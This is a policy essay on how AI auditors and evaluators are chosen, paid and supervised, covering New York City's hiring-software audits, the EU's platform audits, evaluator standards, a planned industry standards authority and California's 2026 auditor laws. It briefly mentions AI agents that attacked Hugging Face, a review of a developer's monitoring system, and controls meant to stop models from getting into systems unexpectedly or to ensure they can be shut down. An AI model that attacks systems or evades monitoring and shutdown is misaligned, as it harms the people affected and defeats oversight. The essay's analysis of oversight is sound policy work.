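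One response is to make audits compulsory and set their terms in law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Jefferson Public Radio's report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy a legal requirement. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. Two laws have been in force long enough to test these views, though neither covers the dangers of frontier models.

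### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to software that scores or ranks job candidates, if it replaces or substantially assists a human decision. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The audit itself is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

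impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the result is more a measurement than an audit finding. As far as this law is concerned, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

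The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the tool's maker or have a financial interest in either. The employer or the maker can still choose the auditor and pay its fee. The city does not license auditors or inspect their work.

Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such software, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the law does not apply to the employer or the employer is ignoring it.

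Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but it is at least as plausible that employers with bad figures decided the law did not apply to them, or stopped using the tool, since publishing evidence of discrimination invites a lawsuit. In that case, as with ratings shopping, the published results would make the tools look fairer than they are, even if the auditors were honest.

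For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had worked with the law. Auditors described trouble getting data from employers and software makers, and people in the trade disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. So auditors depend on others for access, as METR's staff worry, even when the audit is a fairly simple calculation about hiring software and the law requires it.

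The city's consumer protection department, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received only two. Candidates rarely know that software caused their rejection, so complaints were unlikely to reveal much. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about these tools, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

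The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They rechecked the supervisor's work much as the Gujarat study rechecked auditors' pollution readings, and the result was similar, although a possible violation is weaker evidence than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions.

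Since then the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and more active searches for violations. Enforcement had been very limited until then. The fines are also small, up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, though each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

### Europe's audits of large platforms

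The European Union's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a company cannot decide for itself that the law does not apply to it. Article 37 requires each designated company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including those on illegal content, advertising, recommendation algorithms and the assessment of risks to society.

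The rules on independence go further than New York's:

- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the following 12.
- It may not audit the same platform under Article 37 for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.
- It must have proven expertise in risk management and relevant technical skill.

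The platform still chooses its auditor, and an auditor that can keep the job for ten years has a reason to keep the platform happy. The ban on other services also does not stop a firm from auditing a company's accounts and its platform at the same time. Ernst & Young audited Google's and Meta's services under the Act and is the financial auditor of both parent companies, so R in the honesty condition includes the fee for the financial audit, which is much larger than the fee for the platform audit.

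The first reports appeared in late 2024. Most came from the large accounting firms, such as KPMG, which audited TikTok. Among the exceptions, X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specialises in auditing algorithms. The auditor gives a conclusion on each duty (positive, positive with comments, or negative) and then an overall opinion. If the overall opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the recommendations or why it won't.

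Many platforms received negative overall opinions, but a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, and the auditors found compliance with most duties. Still, these auditors were willing to report that a paying client had broken the law in some respect, unlike most auditors in Gujarat under the old system. The law probably helped by requiring a separate conclusion on each duty, which leaves less room for a vague general pass.

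Researchers have been less impressed by the depth of the reports. In *Shortcomings of the First DSA Audits* (2025), the jurist Daniel Holznagel criticised auditors for not reaching a substantive judgement on some of the most important duties. It is much easier to verify that a platform has a complaints form or has written a risk assessment than to judge whether its recommendations harm teenagers. The Act gives little guidance on how much a platform must do about such a risk, and an accounting firm has no obvious reason to dispute a client's view.

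Terzis, Veale and Gaumann had predicted something like this before the first reports came out. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), they warned that traditional audit firms would bring standardised checking to the new work and crowd out the more thorough methods researchers had developed.

The Commission also hasn't needed the audits to find violations. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before X's first audit report, and in December 2025 fined the company €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. Published responses to auditors' recommendations suggest that the audits may have prompted smaller corrections at other platforms. Neither the auditors nor the platforms had to determine whether those corrections made anyone safer online.

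## Can the AI industry supervise its own auditors?

The European Commission can fine a platform, but it does not license or inspect the firms that audit platforms. Most evaluators of frontier models have no supervisor either. Evaluators have responded by writing their own rules, much as American accountants did before 2002. Developers instead plan a body that would set rules for their evaluators.

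Letting AI developers supervise evaluators could do more damage than letting evaluators supervise each other. Evaluators might be too lenient with colleagues, but developers could disqualify the strictest evaluators. Even the old accounting system did not let audited companies such as Enron help decide who could be an auditor.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations and launched with a standard called AEF-1. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the research institute RAND, and a former acting director of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

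SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped write AEF-1 and has published how it applies each part.

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access and resources | Asks for the version closest to release, and for one without safety filters; reports publicly if its access was inadequate | The developer can refuse, and the assessment can go ahead anyway |
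| Conflicts of interest | Accepts no pay that depends on the result and no developer control over its work; discloses any funding | The developer can still choose and pay the evaluator |
| Autonomy | Chooses its methods and controls the write-up; the developer sees a draft and can point out confidential material | The two sides may disagree about what is confidential |
| Transparency | Discloses which tests it ran, with what settings, access and results | Exceptions for sensitive information may cover the most important results |
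| Sensitive information | Withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property, but does not let developers redact unfavourable results; reports whether redactions affect its conclusions | Readers must take the evaluator's word for it |

Much of this is disclosure, which helps a careful reader discount a weak assessment but does not prevent one. The rule on redactions does more. OpenAI's terms for the summer's test of its monitoring system fell well short of SecureBio's practice, while Apollo's November contract comes close to it. A shared standard may have strengthened Apollo's negotiating position, though OpenAI was also under considerable public pressure by then.

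SecureBio's account mentions no inspector, complaints procedure or penalty. A reader who suspected a breach could complain to the evaluator, the forum or a journalist, but an evaluator that ignored the complaint would risk little besides its reputation.

Evaluators can make some of the rules enforceable by writing them into their contracts with developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends contract terms on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection. But normally only the two parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and neither has much reason to sue over a report that was too favorable to the developer.

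### The evaluators' letter

Soon after Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, the evaluators published their conditions. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations called on every frontier developer to let evaluators work inside their companies too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, backed the letter, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

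The letter calls for evaluators with full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. Each developer should also embed several organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree with each other or with its staff. That would make it harder for a developer to hire several evaluators and publicise only the most favourable evaluation, as bond sellers did with ratings.

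Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, seems to fail the condition on other business. Its owner, Accenture, announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. Accenture could therefore lose far more than an evaluation fee if Faculty's findings damaged the relationship. The letter's signatories cannot stop the arrangement.

Evaluators have found editorial control harder to win than the chief executives' promises suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. Three days later Anthropic appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms.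 This policy gives less protection to new firms, which probably need it more. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text.

Reuters also reports that the labs discussed barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets. If the bar applied to whole organisations and not just individual staff, it would also leave each organisation dependent on a single developer.

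The evaluators are closely connected. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to overlapping staff and to shared funding from the effective altruism movement, which has put a lot of money into work on AI risk. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The overlaps are real, although Bak-Coleman, who regards warnings of human extinction as crank claims, is not a neutral observer.

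Overlapping careers matter for discipline, because a member accused of misconduct might face a panel of former colleagues. They may also narrow what evaluators look for. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) cites a warning that evaluators and developers' staff could form an ideological "monoculture" with similar ideas about which risks matter. The overlaps do not show that evaluators favour developers, however, and evaluators who worry about extinction may be harsher on developers than most.

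Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot credibly certify themselves. They want an outside body to approve evaluators and check that they still qualify, an arbitrator to issue binding rulings on disputes over access, and panels of uninvolved evaluators to review contested findings. They work for evaluation organisations themselves and want the market to extend well beyond frontier developers. But their plan specifies who decides when an evaluator and a developer disagree, which AEF-1 seems to leave open.

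### Codes and accreditation

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors tries to build a profession of algorithm auditors. ForHumanity, a nonprofit, writes audit criteria and certifies individual auditors. Such groups can at most revoke a membership or a certificate, and AI auditors generally need neither to practise. The AICPA had the same weakness, but state boards could revoke an accountant's licence.

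ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard, has stronger enforcement. It sets requirements for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on general rules that bar these certifiers from selling consulting on management systems and bar anyone who has advised a client from auditing that client for two years. An accreditor such as ANAB examines a certifier's files, watches some of its audits and hears complaints, and it can suspend or withdraw accreditation. None of the evaluators' own schemes provides an outside investigator like this.

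Accreditation still has some familiar problems. Certifiers pay the accreditor's fees and can often choose between accreditors. At the top of the system, accreditors assess one another under international recognition agreements. Firms without accreditation can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates if customers will accept them. The certificate covers a management system, so even perfect enforcement would reveal little about how dangerous a particular model is.

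### From Hassabis's plan to the Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the body and the US government would back it. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community.

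Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, all frontier models, foreign or domestic, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. About a month earlier, according to TechCentral, the shutdown of the model Fable 5 had shown that Washington could switch off the most powerful models overnight. The industry's sudden interest in a standards body fits the theory that firms regulate themselves when they fear harsher regulation by the government.

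The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, although he still chairs Google DeepMind and plans to spend more time on policy. The White House drafted an executive order for a standards body that would reportedly have answered to the SEC, as FINRA does, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, though it has no special knowledge of AI.

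Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go ahead with a new standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body, whose name is tentative, is expected to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not explained how it would enforce these standards.

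They hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The better-sourced reports describe only a plan, though some news aggregators write as if the authority already exists. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by early December.

Hassabis's body would have tested models itself, while the Standards Authority would also decide who else is fit to test them, which could make the client conflict worse. The hypothetical auditor described earlier has a 40 per cent chance of losing a $3 million client if it fails that client, an expected cost of $1.2 million. Suppose the auditor has three such clients, and failing one also carries a 10 per cent chance of losing its certification and therefore all three clients. The expected cost of failing the client then rises to about $2 million. If only one false pass in twenty is exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor almost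 $40 million to deter a false pass, up from $24 million.

The developers may never abuse this power, and an independent board could stop them from doing so. But the power can still influence an auditor who fears that they might abuse it.

### The White House accord

President Trump met the heads of the AI companies on 29 September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page accord. It includes a promise to work with outside auditors and describes several layers of control, including monitoring what AI systems can do and whether they follow human intentions. The accord signalled that the government would not regulate AI for now, and a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

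The same companies accepted deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement, reports that by the end of December the companies must hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls that keep models from getting into systems unexpectedly. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

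Deadlines help because outsiders can see whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditor will arrive a month before the company has to settle the internal standards that the auditor might be expected to check. The promise is also easy to keep, and thezvi notes that OpenAI already presents its November agreements as meeting the accord.

### How the schemes compare

Four of the conditions that helped self-regulation elsewhere give a rough way to compare these schemes.

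| Scheme | Outside threat | Independent majority | Power to expel auditors | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Weak; no regulator enforces it | No; evaluators run the forum | None apparent | About developers, but not about fellow members |
| Auditor associations' codes | Weak | Unclear | From membership or certification only | Unclear |
| ISO/IEC 42006 with accreditation | Weak where accreditation is voluntary | The accreditor is separate from the certifier, but lives partly on its fees | From accreditation only | Whether a certifier is accredited, but not the accreditor's full reports |
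| Hassabis's proposal | Strong, if Washington backed it | Yes | None described; it would eventually have power over models | Not specified |
| White House draft | Strong, if the SEC oversaw it | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority | Weak; no government oversight | Not announced | It could presumably refuse certification | Not announced |
| White House accord | Political pressure only | It creates no body | None | A timetable for technical controls |

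No scheme meets all four conditions. Accreditation comes closest of those already operating, but it covers the least relevant work. Hassabis's proposal had an independent majority and the prospect of government backing, but the developers have since gone ahead without it. That is a bad sign for the Standards Authority, though its founders could still improve it by giving outsiders most of the board seats and publishing its decisions on auditors.

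### Would it be better than nothing?

Supporters of an industry body can point out that the developers have the money and expertise, and that Congress has been slow. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. The SEC's recent treatment of the PCAOB lends this argument some support, but a body can be independent of the White House without depending on developers such as Google.

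The Council on Foreign Relations' account of FINRA points to a middle position that combines industry funding with federal supervision and a public majority. The Standards Authority has so far adopted only the industry funding.

Experience with the developers' existing association is not very encouraging. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's judgement. xAI was the only major frontier developer that had not joined the forum when Hassabis made his proposal, and a voluntary body can't do much about a company that stays outside.

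Núñez's argument for weak self-regulation supports the case for the Standards Authority only if the alternative is no regulation, but Illinois has already passed a law requiring yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A weak industry body could leave the public worse off if legislators accepted it as a reason to delay or dilute such laws, as Congress did when accountants offered to regulate themselves in 1977.

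### The antitrust problem

The Straits Times reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with these labs and so has an interest in making the accusation, but the concern is serious. Under American antitrust law, competitors can generally write safety standards together, but they can be punished if they use those standards to shut out a rival.

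In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable for an official letter suggesting that a company's boiler safety device was dangerous. An employee of a competing manufacturer sat on the society's committee and had helped arrange the letter. If Google's staff helped write the Standards Authority's rules, Cohere or an evaluator that failed to get certified could bring a similar complaint. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body may have to pay, but only if its procedures are open and balanced. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

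Government oversight would help protect the authority from lawsuits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange told its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas dealer and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court ruled against the exchange, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In 1975 the Court let exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC did supervise those. When the White House draft stalled, the labs lost a possible legal defense as well as a supervisor. Fear of a lawsuit could make the Standards Authority reluctant to disqualify an important auditor.

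Evaluators also have to be careful about antitrust law when they act together. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an American engineering society's ethical rule against competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. Each member of the AI Evaluator Forum can refuse a developer's terms on its own, but an agreement to refuse them together, or to charge the same fees, would carry more legal risk, even if it produced better audits.

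## What do the new laws demand of AI auditors?

A legislature can write rules for auditors without worrying about antitrust law. In September 2026, California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* divides them into two tiers. AB 1405 requires every auditor who does a certain kind of AI audit to register with the state. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a voluntary government credential as independent verification organizations (IVOs).

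Neither act requires any company to have an audit, though California had twice come close to requiring audits of large developers. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers. In 2025 the state passed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An early version also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

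### Who has to register

AB 1405 applies to "covered AI audits", which are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, since SB 53 makes developers follow their frameworks. METR's study of the agents that attacked Hugging Face probably would not, because METR examined how the agents behaved rather than a control that state law requires.

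In the version history that CalMatters reproduces, a draft of SB 813 defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether an AI system or model itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with the wording about internal controls that both acts now use. The change suits accounting firms, which have tested companies' controls for decades, better than it suits evaluators who test models.

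From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. According to the text of AB 1405 on CalMatters, an auditor registers by giving the Government Operations Agency, the state's administrative department, the following:

- its name and contact details, and a description of its services in up to 500 words;
- the California laws under which it does audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
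- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable.

The auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The agency publishes the rest and issues a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising. The agency also expects the auditor to send updates within 90 days of any important change.

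None of these requirements tests whether the auditor is competent. The act does require that the people on an audit collectively have the necessary skills and that they follow widely recognised standards where suitable ones exist. But an auditor can register without showing its competence, and has to show it later only if asked. The agency estimated that the scheme in the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to a Senate committee analysis in the CalMatters bill record.

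### What the independence rules allow

AB 1405 bars a registered auditor from doing a covered audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not, by itself, count as such an interest. The auditee can therefore still choose and pay its auditor, and the act does not address the auditor's fear of losing the client.

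The act bans auditors from auditing anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee. It does not generally ban them from selling other services to the same company. An auditor that earned $20 million a year from a developer for unrelated consulting would have to pass the "reasonably expected" test, and nobody yet knows how strictly the agency will read it. If Faculty's work for Anthropic counts as a covered audit, it would be an interesting case, because Faculty's owner has a joint business with Anthropic.

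Legislators narrowed the rules on changing jobs as the bill went through. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the auditee for 12 months after the audit. It also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final act keeps a weaker form of each:

- A person working on an audit may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the auditee while taking part in it.
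- An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, the auditee employed that person in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

The second change is sensible in such a small field. It lets someone who worked on a developer's marketing audit its security a few months later, but still bars anyone who ran its security from doing so. The first change is harder to defend because an auditor can ask the developer for a job days after signing the report, and anyone planning to do so has a reason to write a report the developer will like. The agency may adopt further professional standards on independence, so it could perhaps bring back a waiting period by regulation.

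### Reports, records and complaints

An audit report must state the audit's scope, objectives and results, and include the documents needed to show the basis for those results. If appropriate, the auditor describes measures that would fix each fault. The report must also state whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, to the extent that the audit covers them.

The most useful part of the report may be the list of limitations. The auditor has to disclose anything within the scope that it did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. If a developer refused to hand over its security logs, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report. But the act requires the auditor to give the report only to the auditee. Nobody has to publish it or send it to the state, so customers and the public may never learn about the missing logs.

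Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so investigators can examine them if an AI system causes harm long after its audit. The requirement alone would not stop an auditor like BF Borgers from faking the files.

Enforcement starts with a complaint. Anyone can report misconduct on the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. It can remove an auditor that broke the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General, but first it must give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The act does not provide for routine inspections or set any fines of its own.

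Complaints did little to enforce New York City's law on hiring software, but AB 1405 at least protects auditors' employees, the people most likely to know about a bad audit. An auditor may not punish employees for reporting violations to the state, or use their contracts to stop them. A junior auditor who saw a colleague invent results could therefore report it.

### Accountants keep their own rules

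Licensed accountants still have to register, but the act treats them as meeting its independence rules and its requirements for reports if they follow California's accountancy law and the American Institute of CPAs' ethics code and standards for such work. Their reports must also cover the subject matter the act requires.

This avoids giving accounting firms two sets of rules, and the accountants' rules are in some respects more detailed than AB 1405's. But it also lets the profession's own association write much of the standard that the state applies to some of the largest firms in the market. If the association relaxed its code, California's standard for those firms would become weaker too, unless the state changed its own accountancy rules.

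Complaints about accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back to the agency. The board can revoke an accountant's licence, a heavier penalty than removal from a list of AI auditors. But it was set up to judge accounting work, and it may struggle to tell whether an auditor properly tested a frontier model's security.

### The government credential

SB 813 was much bolder in its first versions, which would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. A certificate would at first have given the developer an affirmative defence, so a developer sued over an injury could defeat the claim by showing that its model was certified. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, under which the court would have assumed that the developer had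 been careful unless the injured person proved otherwise.

Either version would have made a certificate valuable even if nobody trusted the certifier, much as capital rules made credit ratings valuable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits and that the presumption would cut this to $40 million. The developer would pay up to $60 million for a certificate, and would have a strong reason to look for the certifier most likely to grant one. The presumption might also have made false passes harder to expose, because fewer injured people would have sued, and lawsuits force companies to hand over documents.

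The legislature dropped the presumption. Under the final act, a company's audit that meets an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The company can still present the audit to a jury, but the injured person can respond with evidence that the auditor asked easy questions.

Another draft of the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards. According to a California Assembly analysis, that version had two levels of standard, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and one for systems that substantially exceeded them. The final act instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. In a release, the office of state Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

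To become an IVO, an auditor submits its qualifications, the tests, metrics and methods it plans to use, and supporting documents. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts and manages its conflicts of interest. An IVO must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. That phrase leaves out financial dependence, so an IVO could in principle get nearly all its income from one developer if the agency was satisfied that the money did not affect its judgement.

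The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. The procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, poor records, departures from appropriate standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. The list is good, but the agency can act on it only if it learns of the conduct, and SB 813 does not require it to inspect an IVO's audits.

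Each IVO sends the agency and the legislature an annual report, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods. It also describes any changes to the IVO's application, and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any developer. An IVO may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

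Developers will help shape the criteria through working groups, which the act requires to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They will have much less influence over who may audit them than they would in the planned Standards Authority, because a state agency convenes the groups and makes the decision. The agency must also avoid duplicate work where practicable, by accepting audits done for similar purposes if they meet the act's requirements. If it applies that condition loosely, a management-system certificate could stand in for a serious risk assessment.

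### What the governor brought forward

Nine days after signing the acts, Newsom ordered the agency to hurry. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets these dates:

| Step | Deadline in the acts | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Not mentioned |

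The order sets May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December for the registry, though some law firms' summaries give May for the registry. The order does not mention the ban, which therefore still starts in 2029. Registration will be optional for 13 months, during which removal from the registry will not stop anyone from working.

In the order, Newsom also asked the agency for advice on stronger laws. He asked whether large frontier developers should have IVOs working on their premises, and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents developers file with the state and keep checking that developers can shut their models down.

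### The November recommendations

The agency responded with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with advice from Newsom's panel of four experts. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates it to 16 November. The recommendations would make the voluntary credential compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would undergo independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

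IVOs would need a licence. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the state could revoke the licence of an IVO that was not independent or expert enough, and that officials might assign IVOs to developers. If unlicensed firms could not do the compulsory work, losing its licence would hurt an IVO far more than losing an optional credential.

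The licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continually. Continual assessment would help with the problem of outdated results that Brundage and colleagues raised. But an evaluator who spends years inside one company may gradually come to accept practices that a newcomer would question, as Moore and colleagues describe for accountants.

IVOs would also give state regulators their unredacted findings. OpenAI controlled what the public learned from the summer's review of its monitoring system, but under this rule the state would at least have seen the whole report. Regulators could compare reports on different developers and notice if one IVO never found anything wrong. They would have to protect some very sensitive files and have staff who could understand them. Someone would also have to examine the IVO's own files or repeat some of its tests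 to judge how carefully it worked, because even unredacted findings don't show that.

Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* highlights another change, which would require developers to prove that they complied with the standards. If they could not, a court could bar them from any further model development until they did. At present, an evaluator refused access to a system may have nothing to report. Under this change, the evaluator could report that compliance was unproven, and the developer would bear the consequences.

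None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026 and would have to pass it. Newsom supports the plan, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed its proposals on standards and independent verification. Wiblin, who supports the plan and wants the state to move fast, says an ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect at once but needs two thirds of both houses. A special session would need only a simple majority, and its laws take effect about three months after it ends. Wiblin concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every lab in depth. If the state made audits compulsory before there were enough, it could have to choose between lowering its standards and missing its own deadlines, as Europe did with medical devices.

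Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out SB 53 affects AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### Illinois requires an audit and New York does not

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. Illinois has gone furthest on audits, requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. But its law sets only minimal requirements for who qualifies as an auditor.

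California has done almost the reverse. It sets a fairly detailed test for IVOs but does not require developers to hire one. The history of credit ratings suggests that requiring audits without a detailed test for auditors is the riskier approach. A developer in Illinois that wants an easy audit can look for a formally independent but inexperienced auditor, and the law gives the state little basis to object.

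Illinois could borrow California's test, for example by accepting only auditors that California has designated as IVOs. The order sets a deadline of May 2027 for the IVO criteria, which leaves just enough time to do this before the first Illinois audits. Requiring registration in California would help less, because registration does not test competence. California's registration rule also probably does not cover an audit done only for Illinois, since "state law" in a California statute normally means California's own law.

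New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly follows SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The disclosure will show whether a developer used one, but it may not show who chose the evaluator's questions or what the developer removed from the answers.

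### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require developers to hire licensed IVOs, combining an audit requirement like Illinois's with a credential like California's. The bill had not passed by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

A federal licence would spare auditors from meeting a different test in each state. It would also make it harder for developers to lobby one state by threatening to move to another. But if the federal law preempted (overrode) state laws and the federal licensing office turned out to be weak, no state could make up for it with its own inspections. The SEC's recent cuts to the PCAOB's budget show how quickly a change of administration can affect a federal supervisor of auditors.

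Wiblin reports hearing in Washington that the current Congress is very unlikely to preempt state AI laws, and expects the next one to struggle to find the votes to replace California's rules with much weaker ones. Wiblin thinks companies are more likely to challenge state laws in court.

### Few AI systems need an outside audit in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses notified bodies, as the EU's medical device rules do, but does not require them for every high-risk system. Makers of software for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, which the Act classes as high-risk, can check their own compliance. Among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, may need a notified body. Even then, the maker can do its own check if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

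The rules for products that already need outside certification also cover AI built into them. The certifier that examines a medical device will examine its AI as well, although many device certifiers are still working through a backlog of old certificates.

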